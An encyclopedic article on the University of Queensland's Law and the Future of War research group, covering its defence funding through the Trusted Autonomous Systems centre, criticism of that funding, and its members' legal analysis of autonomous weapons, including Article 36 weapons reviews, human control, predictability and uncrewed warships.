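# The Law and the Future of War research group at the University of Queensland

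## The group's people, history and funding

Law and the Future of War is a research group at the University of Queensland's law school in Brisbane, Australia. Its members study how international law applies to new military technology, especially ships, aircraft and weapons that can do part of their work without a person directing them. Its leader is Rain Liivoja, an Estonian-born professor of international law. On its introductory page, *Law and the Future of War*, the group describes its subject as how law "constrains, enables or ignores technological change" in matters of security. As the word "enables" indicates, the group did not set out to treat law only as a restraint on these machines.

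Most of the research starts from international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which limits how wars are fought. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military targets from civilian property, and to attack only combatants and military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take steps to spare civilians, such as checking what the target is or choosing a different weapon. In *Australia Out of the Loop*, a report for the disarmament organisation SafeGround, Caldwell (2020) argues that a machine could not follow these rules without human judgement. One of Caldwell's examples is a child who picks up a gun from the ground. Software that treats anyone holding a gun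 as a combatant would misidentify the child, while a soldier might hold fire.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. This definition does not specify how much a commander decided beforehand about the place, time and kind of target. In *Degrees of Defence*, Stanley (2025) quotes a very similar definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which describes such systems as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Caldwell instead defines "fully autonomous weapons" by the absence of meaningful human control. Because that definition includes the objection to these weapons, two people who agree on how a weapon works can still disagree about whether it counts.

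The group's main funder was the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre (TAS), a Brisbane-based body that brings the Department of Defence together with companies and universities. TAS exists to develop military robots and AI and to build an industry that can supply them. *Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre*, a page on the Australian Army website The Cove, gives the centre's aim as improving the competitiveness, productivity and sustainability of Australian industry. The group's main funding therefore came from an organisation with an interest in seeing autonomous systems enter service.

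### How the group began and who worked in it

Liivoja came to Queensland in 2018 as an associate professor, after about six years at the University of Melbourne, and became a full professor in 2023, according to The Conversation's *Rain Liivoja*. The university gives no founding date for the group. The University of Queensland's *People* lists two research assistants from 2019, Samara Cassar and Julius Moller, among the group's former staff, so the group must have started in 2018 or 2019. The later year seems more likely because the TAS grant arrived then and provided money to hire people.

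The earliest event on the University of Queensland's *Law and the Future of War* calendar is a talk on autonomous naval vessels on 15 October 2019. The speakers were Simon McKenzie, a research fellow at the law school, and Rob McLaughlin, a professor of military law at UNSW Canberra, the University of New South Wales campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Tim McFarland, whose title by then included the group's name, gave a seminar on autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law in September 2020. Later events covered a broader range of topics. In October 2021 the group held a panel on Australia's plan to build nuclear submarines under AUKUS, its security pact with Britain and the United States, and in September 2022 it organised a workshop on how countries' domestic military law deals with new technology.

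The publication list, the University of Queensland's *Research Papers*, shows a fairly clear division of labour. In a 2020 article, McKenzie asked when an uncrewed vessel counts as a ship under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which matters because the convention gives its rights of navigation to ships. In another article, he dealt with uncrewed vessels that carry out military surveillance in a state's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea in which that state controls the resources. Eve Massingham wrote about why communication matters legally for a military aircraft that flies itself, and then about the armed forces' use of the radio spectrum.

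McFarland wrote about how much human intervention an autonomous attack requires. Damian Copeland and Lauren Sanders worked with Liivoja on legal review, in which a state checks whether international law permits the use of a weapon before adopting it. Brendan Walker-Munro wrote about whether the Australian military owes a duty of care to people its autonomous systems injure, whether manufacturers should be liable even when nobody can prove fault, and whether a soldier must ever disobey orders that involve such a system.

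Much of this work concerns peacetime or Australian domestic law, and rather little is about "killer robots" in the ordinary sense. In 2022, for instance, McKenzie published a paper on how automated equipment complicates the armed forces' compliance with workplace health and safety law. Most of the papers came with a short policy brief, so the group evidently wrote for officials as well as other academics. In 2023 and 2024 it turned more to reports. These included two from expert meetings on legal review and two from workshops, one on responsibility for autonomous systems and one on assurance, which means showing that a system will behave as intended.

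### Where the money came from

The Australian government set out the Next Generation Technologies Fund in its 2016 Defence White Paper to pay for research on emerging military technology. Part of the fund went to new research centres that joined the Department of Defence with industry and universities. TAS, which Caldwell dates to 2017, was the first of them. It received A$50 million for its first seven years, and the Queensland government also contributed money. Defence Connect's *TAS an Australian leader in trusted uncrewed and autonomous systems* reports 23 projects and two "common-good activities" at the centre, with six projects and one activity drawing on the federal fund.

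TAS in turn paid for the Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems. According to the University of Queensland's *Programme on the Ethics and Law of Trusted Autonomous Systems*, the programme ran from January 2019 to June 2024, and its members were Liivoja and Jai Galliott of the University of New South Wales. The University of Queensland's announcement, *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019), put the programme at A$9 million over five years and called it the world's biggest investment in understanding the social side of military robotics. If the whole sum came out of the initial A$50 million, ethics and law received nearly a fifth of it, a large share for a centre that mainly builds things.

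The A$9 million covered both universities, so it was not the group's own budget. The Canberra Times' *Killer robots spark row between uni defence over academic freedom* explained that UNSW Canberra had the ethics part, worth A$4 million, and Queensland had the legal part. The newspaper did not give a figure for Queensland's share, which may not be the remaining A$5 million because the total may have covered other costs. It is also doubtful that the two universities received the full amount, since the UNSW contract ended on 12 February 2021 with three years still to run.

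Liivoja also received non-defence funding from the Branco Weiss Fellowship, a Swiss programme for early-career researchers. It supported a project on military bioscience, meaning the drugs, devices and other techniques that might raise or lower a soldier's performance. According to the Branco Weiss Fellowship's *Rain Liivoja*, Liivoja planned to map the existing law, identify the techniques likely to strain it, and propose changes. One of the resulting papers, written with Luke Chircop, examined whether an enhanced soldier legally counts as a weapon.

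The fellowship ran from 2014 to 2019, so it began at Melbourne. The University of Queensland's *Professor Rain Liivoja* lists the Queensland grant as running from 2018 to 2021, and adds a second Branco Weiss grant, for 2019 to 2021, on ethical perspectives in the human neurosciences. Liivoja had defence funding before TAS, as the fellowship's list of awards includes a 2015 research agreement between the University of Melbourne and the Department of Defence.

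### Defence money and independence

The sharpest criticism of the group has come from SafeGround, which belongs to the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and wants a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. In the 2020 report, Caldwell reviews the work of TAS and calls the programme with Queensland and UNSW Canberra the "most worrying initiative". Caldwell mentions the university and the funding but not the research group, and argues that the attempt to program ethics into autonomous weapons is misguided and helps the government justify its refusal to support a ban.

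The first complaint does not accurately describe what happened in Queensland. The group's publications are legal analysis, and none on the list looks like an attempt to write rules into a weapon's software. The university is partly to blame for the confusion, because its 2019 announcement began with the aim to "embed ethics and the law into autonomous defence systems".

The second complaint is harder to answer, because even excellent legal research can give a government something to cite in support of its position. But Australia told the UN talks in November 2017 that a sweeping prohibition was premature, as Caldwell also reports, and that was more than a year before the programme began. The programme therefore cannot have produced the government's position, though it may have supported it.

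SafeGround's other publications are milder or address other issues. Byrne, who edited Caldwell's report, conceded a month before it came out that not all collaboration between universities and defence is a problem, and gave autonomous take-off and landing as a harmless example (*Universities, Autonomy and Defence*, 2020). Stanley (2025) objects to secrecy, arguing that Australia has no central public database of defence-funded research and that the money moves through so many hubs and partnerships that outsiders struggle to trace it. Stanley describes both TAS and the fund behind it but leaves the University of Queensland out of the survey of institutions. The complaint applies only partly to this group, since the funder, the dates and the programme's leaders are all public, but the amount that the university received is not.

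The most concrete evidence of how TAS behaved as a funder comes from the UNSW half of the programme. According to The Canberra Times, researchers there objected to what they saw as attempts to control their research and its results, and the contract ended after a formal complaint about academic freedom. The newspaper relied on one unnamed person for that sequence of events. It also mentioned personality clashes, and both UNSW and the Department of Defence described the ending as mutual. One reported source of friction was a survey in which most trainee officers were unwilling to deploy alongside machines that could use force independently, an awkward finding for TAS. The newspaper reported no such quarrel in Queensland, where the legal work continued for three more years. TAS may have left the lawyers alone, or they may never have produced a result it objected to.

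Sian Troath, a researcher on Australian defence policy and trust, has a more general concern that applies even without interference. In *The circulation of power and ethics in AI, robotics, and autonomy*, an essay in Circus Bazaar that cites the A$9 million programme, Troath argues that defence organisations treat ethics as something to acquire, a problem to solve on the way to military advantage and public acceptance. Marketing by Trusted Autonomous Systems lends this some weight, since its one-page profile for industry lists "Unique Ethics & Law" support among the things that set it apart. Troath, who has also done research under a defence contract, argues that funders have a large say in which questions get asked, but does not conclude that the researchers are compromised.

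The publication list supports Troath on that narrower point. Four of the group's five papers on military bioscience date from 2018 or 2019, and nearly all its later publications concern autonomy or cyber operations. This shift suggests that the funder's interests determined the topic, whatever freedom the researchers had within it. The change is to be expected when a large grant for autonomy overtakes a fellowship for bioscience, and it is not a sign of bad faith.

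The group was open about the arrangement. *Eve Massingham*, her biography at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, states that the group receives Australian Government funding through TAS and that the opinions are the author's own. Readers can consider this when judging the group's work, although they cannot determine from it whether a different funder would have led to different papers.

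Liivoja has argued in favour of working with the military. The University of Queensland's *Shaping the laws of autonomous military systems* describes how a small circle of government and military lawyers once set the laws of war, and in it Liivoja welcomes the fact that NGOs, think tanks and universities now take part in every discussion of arms control. He argues that if the public is to trust the armed forces with autonomous systems, someone has to help ensure that the systems meet legal and ethical standards. He also says Australia needs to invest in defence technology because its small force has so much land and sea to watch.

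It is a good argument for including outsiders in the discussion, but it does not settle whether the insiders should pay them. The practical defence of paying them is presumably that few other bodies would have spent millions of dollars on the law of uncrewed ships.

The group's closest tie to its funder, TAS, is a 2022 paper by Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* describes the making of Athena AI, a tool that supports targeting decisions. Four of the paper's six authors worked at TAS, including its chief executive, Jason Scholz. The other two were Stephen Bornstein of Athena AI, the company that makes the tool, and Liivoja. The group lists the paper among its own publications.

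Athena AI's software looks for signs of surrender or injury, for non-combatants and for protected symbols, and warns the operator that the person or object is not a lawful target. One example of where this might help is a vehicle driving through a city, because the likely harm to people and buildings nearby changes with every street, and the legal assessment changes with it. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios of hard decisions, and lawyers, philosophers and ethicists turned them into a 70-page legal and ethical framework in workshops. The team reviews the framework every six months. The team also keeps a table of ethical risks that names who must deal with each one and by when.

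This is a sensible way to run such a project, and Caldwell was fairly positive about a TAS project to advise operators on the law and ethics of fire missions. But the paper offers little evidence that the tool works. Roberson and colleagues report that the project produced a genuine ethics-focused culture and that the company's reputation brought it more business, but they give no error rates and leave testing and evaluation largely to the future. They were also judging their own work, since two of them, Scholz and Kate Devitt, had helped write the defence report whose method the paper applies. A US company has since bought Athena AI. The software's makers described it as a way to protect civilians, but according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare*, publicity for an armed autonomous ground vehicle now presents it as part of the vehicle.

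Another overlap appears in Devitt and Copeland (2022), *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*. Devitt lists both the university and TAS as affiliations, and the two authors thank McFarland and Massingham for their help. People in a small field in one city will know each other, and the authors disclosed these links. Even so, for a few years the group and its funder worked as close colleagues rather than as a distant recipient and grant-giver.

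### Since the grant ended

The TAS programme finished in June 2024, and the newest reports on the group's publication list date from that year. Related work has since come out under the name of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS), of which Liivoja is a director. The law school published the group's podcast, which Sanders and McKenzie edit, until July 2024. APILS has published it since, keeping the title *Law and the Future of War*. The reports on legal review from the 2023 and 2024 expert meetings came from the University of Queensland, while Copeland and Liivoja published the 2025 report through APILS in Sydney.

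The institute shares the group's subject and many of its people, but neither the institute's podcast page nor Liivoja's university profile describes it as the group's successor, and the group has not formally closed. A biography of Liivoja on HCSS's *GC REAIM Expert* page, online in mid-2025, still described him as the group's leader. By December 2026, his University of Queensland profile listed the TAS and Branco Weiss grants under past funding and mentioned the institute but not the group.

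The University of Queensland still had a members' page for the group in November 2026, which listed six people. Only Liivoja was listed with a regular post at the law school. Massingham was an honorary senior research fellow, McKenzie an honorary fellow and Sanders an adjunct associate professor, titles that universities generally give to people whose main job is elsewhere. Copeland and McFarland were listed without a university title, and Walker-Munro was no longer on the page.

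## Legal review of autonomous weapons

The group's members have worked with governments most closely on legal review, and they have kept publishing about it since the grant ended. A state's duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. In 2025, Liivoja and Netta Goussac, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, published *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* on Articles of War, a blog on the law of armed conflict based at the US Military Academy at West Point. They recount that some of the states that negotiated the protocol wanted an international mechanism to assess new weapons. The idea did not win wide support, so each state reviews its own weapons.

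### What Article 36 requires

The text requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether the protocol, or any other rule of international law that binds the state, would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances". Liivoja and Sean Watts of West Point quote the text in Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024).

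States can choose their own reviewers. According to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, the reviewer can be a standing committee, a single defence official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser. The reviewer needs enough legal knowledge to apply all the relevant rules and enough technical understanding to follow the test results. For AI, this probably rules out most field commanders. A state that buys a weapon must also carry out its own review rather than rely on the seller's assurances or another state's approval.

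The duty to review begins early, because "study" includes research that a state pays companies or universities to do. A review at that stage can be fairly light, followed by a more intensive one during development and another before the weapon enters service. A modified weapon counts as new if the change is material. In Buchan's example, software that defends a state's own networks needs another review if programmers alter it to pursue attackers into the attackers' own networks. A drone made lighter to save fuel does not need one.

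The definition of a "means" of warfare is less clear. Buchan includes equipment that does no harm itself but directly affects a force's ability to attack, and cites Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders in support. On that view, Israel's Lavender system, which marks suspected members of armed groups as possible targets, needs a legal review even though people make the final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

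Copeland describes the usual method in Articles of War's *A Functional Approach* (2024). The reviewer first decides whether the item needs a review, and then whether a specific rule bans or restricts it, as treaties do for some kinds of weapon. The reviewer next applies the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that have indiscriminate effects. Finally, the state may add its own policy limits. Throughout, the reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not its possible misuse.

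A reviewer can find the weapon lawful, unlawful, or lawful with restrictions. Buchan suggests, for example, that a reviewer could approve an autonomous incendiary weapon for use against structures and empty vehicles but forbid its use against people. Goussac and Liivoja argued in Articles of War that a finding that the weapon's normal use is unlawful should override any advice in its favour. If the reviewer finds the weapon lawful, the decision-maker may still refuse to buy it for technical, ethical or strategic reasons.

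### What autonomy changes

The traditional method of legal review leaves out most of the rules on targeting because it assumes that a person will apply them. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) illustrates this with a heavy machine gun. If a soldier fires the gun, the reviewer need not ask whether it can tell a civilian from a combatant or recognise someone who is surrendering, but if it is part of a system that defends itself autonomously, the reviewer has to examine the targeting rules in detail.

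This is compatible with the group's view that the machine is not a kind of soldier. In *Autonomous weapon systems*, a University of Queensland explainer from October 2020, the group argued that the duties of distinction and proportionality stay with the people who plan and decide on attacks. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon remains responsible for the attack, but can only meet that responsibility by knowing how the weapon is likely to behave, which the state learns through the review.

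In their 2022 article *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems*, Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders argue in part, according to Buchan, that a reviewer can attach conditions to a weapon's use. For a mortar, for example, the reviewer may recommend against firing at military targets close to civilians unless the military advantage outweighs the risk. A reviewer can also set conditions for an autonomous weapon that identifies targets well in some settings and badly in others. Legal review is therefore a reasonable response to the worry that an autonomous weapon will make mistakes, provided that testers can discover when it makes them.

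Legal review is a poor response to the moral objection that no machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Article 36 requires a legal assessment, and Buchan says explicitly that it does not require an ethical one. The objection might enter a review only through the Martens clause, an old provision that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty rule applies. Some lawyers think a weapon that breaks no other rule must still satisfy those principles, which could rule out many autonomous weapons. Buchan thinks state practice does not support this and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules. Sanders and Copeland include the clause among the things a reviewer considers but do not say how much weight it should have.

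### The functional approach

Copeland developed a fuller method in a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University. *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)* concludes that the traditional review cannot determine whether an autonomous weapon is lawful, and proposes an extra step called a functional review. In this step, the reviewer assesses whether the software can lawfully perform each of its functions that targeting law regulates, such as identifying a target.

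For each function, the reviewer identifies the relevant rules, the standard of performance the state will accept and the setting in which the weapon will operate. Testers then try the weapon in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactical situations. The reviewer can use the results to judge the legal risk, decide how much human control the weapon needs, and confirm who is responsible for it. Sanders and Copeland give the example of a drone that can recognise a military target to the required standard from 300 metres, but only from 30 metres through smoke or cloud, so the reviewer would restrict its use accordingly.

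In Galić, a case from the wars in the former Yugoslavia, an international tribunal required a "reasonable belief" that a target was lawful. That test depends on a person's state of mind, so it is hard to turn into a standard for a machine, which has only an error rate. Sanders and Copeland suggest that a state could hold a machine to a higher standard than a soldier for ethical or policy reasons, but they do not propose a figure.

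An error rate can also mislead, because the share of detections that are wrong depends on the mix of objects scanned. Suppose a classifier (the software that labels what the sensors pick up) detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. If it scans 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military vehicles, it flags 19 of them and about 20 of the other 980, so about half its detections are wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 objects are military vehicles, it flags 190 of them and 16 of the other 800, so only about 8% of its detections are wrong.

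The software is equally good in both areas, but the first contains more innocent objects that it could misidentify. To achieve the same 8% there, its makers would have to cut the rate of false flags from 2% to about 0.16%. It is hard to see how a detection that is as likely to be wrong as right could support a reasonable belief.

Approval must therefore specify where the weapon may be used, because a commander who knows only the two test scores cannot tell a safe deployment from a reckless one. Even a geographical limit may go out of date. If an armoured column withdraws overnight, the road it used may carry mostly civilian traffic by morning.

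Copeland also wants the review to cover the weapon's whole life. Lawyers would first tell the designers what the state's legal obligations are, then determine whether the finished weapon is lawful, and monitor it in service. In the 2020 article with Sanders, Copeland had already suggested that lawyers take part in state-sponsored research, and mentioned TAS as one place to do it.

The Australian Defence Force has since adopted much of this. By March 2024 it had revised its guide to legal review, adding a part on new technology based on the functional step, and it planned to trial the step over the next 12 to 24 months. This is probably the clearest case of a group member's work changing government practice, though Copeland did not have to persuade the government from outside. *Legal review of autonomous weapons*, an episode of the podcast *Law and the Future of War*, describes Copeland as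 a part-time research fellow in the group, a serving member of the Defence Force and a director of a private legal practice specialising in weapon reviews. By 2024 Copeland was the Defence Force's director of operations and international law. These overlapping roles gave the method practical grounding, but they also make Australia's adoption of it weaker evidence of its merit than another country's would be.

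### After a weapon enters service

Weapons that keep learning in the field are especially hard to review. Tim McFarland and Zena Assaad discussed them in a 2023 article in *Ethics and Information Technology*, which the University of Queensland lists among the group's publications. When a system learns only during development, reviewers can test the same version that soldiers will use. If it keeps learning after that, they would have to foresee what it might encounter and how it would change in response, which McFarland and Assaad think may be infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained systems.

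Article 36 exists to stop unlawful weapons before anyone uses them. Even if a weapon is reviewed again at intervals, a review may come after the weapon has acted on something it learned. McFarland and Assaad propose that each review cover both the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next one. Designers would then have to restrict how far the weapon can change between reviews.

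They also distinguish between a weapon that gets better at the same task and one that starts to behave differently. A system that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target has only improved, and needs no new review as long as the risk of unlawful behaviour has not grown. If it learns to attack closer to civilians than the original reviewers assumed, it needs a new review. This distinction is sensible but nearly circular, because someone has to assess the legal risk to know whether it has grown. It works best if engineers build the limit into the software, so that reviewers can check the limit instead of every change. Even then, weapons with different experiences may learn different things, and reviewers may struggle to get access to any of them during a war.

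Buchan disagrees with the Australian approach, arguing that Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change and imposes no duty of continuous review. The practical difference may be smaller than it seems. A state cannot know that a learning weapon has changed materially unless someone monitors it, so Buchan's reading also requires some monitoring, whether or not it counts as part of the review.

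Ordinary software updates raise the same problem. Articles of War's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise them. The army using the weapon would want to update its software within hours. A full legal review would take far longer, but a hurried update that trains the system to classify odd-looking vehicles as tanks could put civilian vehicles at risk.

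A weapons review may become evidence if an attack goes wrong. Massingham and McKenzie linked weapons reviews to criminal trials in a 2021 book chapter, *Testing knowledge: weapons reviews of autonomous weapons systems and the international criminal trial*. A war crimes prosecution usually depends on what the accused intended and knew. If a review warned that a weapon could not identify civilians in bad weather, and a commander who had read the warning used it in a storm, the review would be valuable evidence for the prosecution. A commander who had followed the review's conditions could use the same document in defence. But a warning that never reached the commander proves little about what the commander knew, and a court may never see a classified review.

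### The expert meetings

The Australian government has convened three expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons, and members of the group helped write each report. Officials, academics, people from industry and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) attended the first meeting, in Sydney on 28–30 March 2023. As Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski explain in *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Articles of War, 2024), the participants started from 18 discussion points that the group had drawn from states' submissions to the UN talks. They expanded these into 30 "elements of possible good practice".

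The meeting identified more problems than it solved. Participants discussed which modifications call for a further review, where the review ends and a legal adviser's work during operations begins, and whether some of the supposed difficulties with autonomy are common to all weapons. Several wanted the people who use a weapon, and their lawyers, to know the conditions under which the reviewer approved it. According to The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*, the meeting concluded that more openness and information sharing were the key to getting all states to carry out reviews.

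Copeland chaired the second meeting, in Sydney on 16–18 April 2024. The introduction to its report, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Weapons* (2024), lists experts from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Government experts spent the first day describing their national practice. Later topics included the security of the weapons, the role industry should play, and whether "legal review" means the process or its result. The group was also still discussing how to define key terms.

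Buchan's article shows how practice differs among those eight states. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives. Britain reviews equipment that another country's forces already use, and reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability. Switzerland argued in a joint paper with the Netherlands that a review of a missile system must include a targeting sensor installed as part of it. The states could agree on good practice despite having different reasons for following it. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

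The third meeting took place at the UN's Palais des Nations in Geneva on 10–11 March 2025, and APILS helped the Australian government run it. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Copeland and Liivoja, 2025) describes a first day of national presentations, as in the previous year, followed by discussion of how the ICRC, civil society and academics were supporting states' reviews.

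The meetings have given military lawyers a place to compare methods, which they mostly lacked before. But the 2024 report described the participants as a community of "like-minded" states. The eight did not include China, Russia or Turkey. According to Copeland's thesis, Turkey's Kargu-2 drone was the first autonomous weapon on record in an armed conflict. Agreement among like-minded states is useful, but it will be harder to get other states to adopt the same practices, and it is unclear whether they will.

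### Whether national reviews are enough

Critics have long doubted that states can be trusted to judge their own weapons. In a briefing paper for the UN talks, Article 36 (2016), a disarmament group named after the provision, welcomed better reviews but argued that national reviews were not enough to address the concerns about autonomous weapons. Liivoja has accepted much of this criticism. In *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*, published in Articles of War, he wrote that only a handful of states appear to carry out reviews, that fewer still publish them, and that each state's own reading of the law inevitably affects the result.

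More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, and Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review their weapons. Others may do so in secret, but most parties are probably ignoring a binding obligation. Estonia and Finland have formalised their procedures, and France has issued instructions for reviewers. Liivoja thinks the UN debate encouraged this kind of interest, but admits that it is hard to separate cause from coincidence.

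*Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) gives the most developed reply, arguing that reviews are "essential but insufficient". They are essential partly because the law requires them, a requirement Goussac and Liivoja base on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions as well as Article 36. Article 1, which also binds states outside the protocol, obliges every party to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. A state that fields a military AI system without checking whether it can be used lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. This argument also covers systems that are not weapons in the ordinary sense and systems that change after they enter service.

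Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a review before a state fields a weapon, but considers the duty narrower than Article 36. For instance, it concerns only humanitarian law, while an Article 36 review must also cover human rights and environmental law. In any case, a state that already neglects a specific treaty obligation seems unlikely to change its behaviour because lawyers have identified a more general one.

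Goussac and Liivoja's other reason is that no international body inspects military AI the way inspectors check nuclear and chemical programmes. Until one does, reviews are the main way for a state to show others that its systems can be used lawfully. Goussac and Liivoja ask governments to explain how and when they conduct reviews and which standards they apply, but not to publish results or technical details.

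This is realistic, and it partly answers the complaint about secrecy. Outsiders can learn from Australia's guide, for example, what reviewers are supposed to ask, but not whether the reviewers were competent, whether anyone followed their conditions, or whether they have ever rejected a weapon. Observers abroad may therefore find it hard to tell whether a state with an impressive document also has a thorough procedure.

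Goussac and Liivoja have spent years promoting legal reviews, but they argue that reviews are not enough. Companies often hold the test data that reviewers need, and may withhold it to protect trade secrets or avoid liability. They increasingly supply AI as a service that they keep updating, so there may be no finished product to review. An enemy could also tamper with the training data in a way that ordinary testing would miss. States can adapt their review methods to some of these problems, and Goussac and Liivoja think they should.

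Even with better methods, reviewers could only apply existing law. In the early UN talks, the states that most favoured legal reviews were also the most opposed to new rules, which made reviews look like an alternative to a treaty. Liivoja has called the choice between the two false, because any new treaty would depend on national reviewers to apply it. Reviewers could check whether a weapon met an agreed minimum of human control, but they could not set that minimum for other states.

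## Human control, responsibility and cyber operations

Existing law may require a minimum level of human control, although no treaty states one. IHL does not mention autonomous weapons and contains very little about how people must control weapons of any kind. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, a 2022 article with a policy brief, McFarland infers a minimum from people's existing duties. Those who plan or decide on an attack must take precautions, and those who carry it out must take constant care to spare civilians. They must therefore be able to intervene in the weapon's operation enough to meet those duties.

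McFarland uses "intervention" to mean direct handling of the weapon, such as assessing a target, aiming or pulling a trigger. Armed forces also control weapons more broadly through training, rules of engagement, vetting of targets and legal review, and can still do this when the weapon is autonomous. The person responsible for the weapon needs enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough ability to change that behaviour if circumstances change.

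It is difficult to say how much human intervention is enough. Some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard, but in practice states tolerate missiles that nobody can steer after launch and mines that lie unattended for long periods. McFarland treats intervention as a way of managing risk. A soldier with a rifle has a duty to use it in a certain way, but the software in an autonomous weapon does part of the operator's job, so the operator's task is to watch for anything that makes an unlawful attack unacceptably likely, and to respond. One such danger is "runaway failure", where the weapon goes wrong and nobody can stop it. On this view, a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles over empty sea might need very little intervention, while the same gun near a busy air route might need constant supervision.

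The main weakness of this test is the word "unacceptably". Two governments could apply the test in good faith and reach different answers. Official policies are no more precise. According to The Cove, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

A rule that a person must approve every attack would be clearer than McFarland's standard, but it might achieve less. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved AI-generated targets in an average of 20 seconds. Those operators could refuse a target, but they can hardly have learned much about it in that time. McFarland's standard handles this better because it requires information as well as the power to intervene.

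Liivoja puts less weight on intervention during the attack. He and Ann Väljataga, a legal researcher at NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, edited *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). In it, they point out that armed forces want autonomous systems because these can be faster or more precise than people, an advantage that would be lost if an operator second-guessed every step. They think people can also comply with the law by making decisions beforehand or restricting where the system operates, and that most cases will need some combination of these methods.

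The two approaches differ in emphasis, since McFarland accepts that some weapons cannot be recalled. But the difference matters when a drone loses its radio link. Its operator no longer has the information and influence that McFarland considers necessary, while Liivoja and Väljataga's approach focuses on the limits that people set before launch.

### Predictability

Limits set in advance are useful only if people can foresee what the weapon will do within them. Liivoja examined this in an article on predictability for a 2026 special issue of the *Australian Army Journal*, which Assaad, Dorsey and Renic edited. The abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), recounts how a technical description became a proposed legal standard. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN body in which states discuss autonomous weapons,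 has repeatedly considered requiring these weapons to be "adequately predictable" but has never agreed to do so. National policies on military AI mostly avoid the term.

Liivoja distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Roughly, a system is technically predictable if it performs consistently under known conditions, and operationally predictable if its users can foresee what it will do in the place and against the enemy they actually face. The case for a predictability standard is that it has a basis in existing IHL and engineers can test whether a system meets it. A commander who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot judge, for example, whether an attack would be proportionate.

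The case against using the term "predictability" is that it is open-ended and that criteria for it are hard to set in advance. The concept also overlaps with reliability, traceability and explainability, and armed forces want to be unpredictable to their enemies. Liivoja concludes that any future agreement should spell out what predictability requires.

This seems right, because calling a weapon predictable or unpredictable does not show how dangerous it is to civilians. An anti-personnel mine is highly predictable, since it explodes under whoever steps on it, but that does not make it safe for civilians. A drone that varies its route at random is unpredictable, but this is harmless if its choice of targets is predictable. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, so the definition of "unpredictable" would decide which weapons the ban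 covers. The practical objection to Liivoja's proposal is that states that could not agree on the words "adequately predictable" may find a detailed definition even harder to accept.

### Who commands an uncrewed warship

The law also regulates the command of ships and aircraft. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to be commanded by a commissioned officer and to have a crew subject to military discipline. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* traces this definition to the late 19th century, when it distinguished warships from privateers, the private ships that governments licensed to attack enemy shipping. The definition still matters because only warships have the right to attack at sea in wartime, so a navy that sends an uncrewed vessel into battle needs to know whether the vessel qualifies as a warship.

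In *Command in the Age of Autonomy* (2020), Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja considered how autonomous a vessel can be and still be under command. A remotely controlled vessel poses no great difficulty, because its operator is just elsewhere. A vessel that only follows a program written by military personnel is arguably under command too. They were much less sure about a vessel that learns from its surroundings, and asked whether it would be enough for a member of the armed forces to supervise the learning. They thought that at some level of autonomy nobody would command the vessel any longer and it would cease to be a warship.

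They also noticed that the rules for aircraft had already loosened without much explanation. The Australian, New Zealand and Danish forces count some pre-programmed or automated aircraft as military aircraft and specify no upper limit on autonomy. States did not seem to have made the same change for warships.

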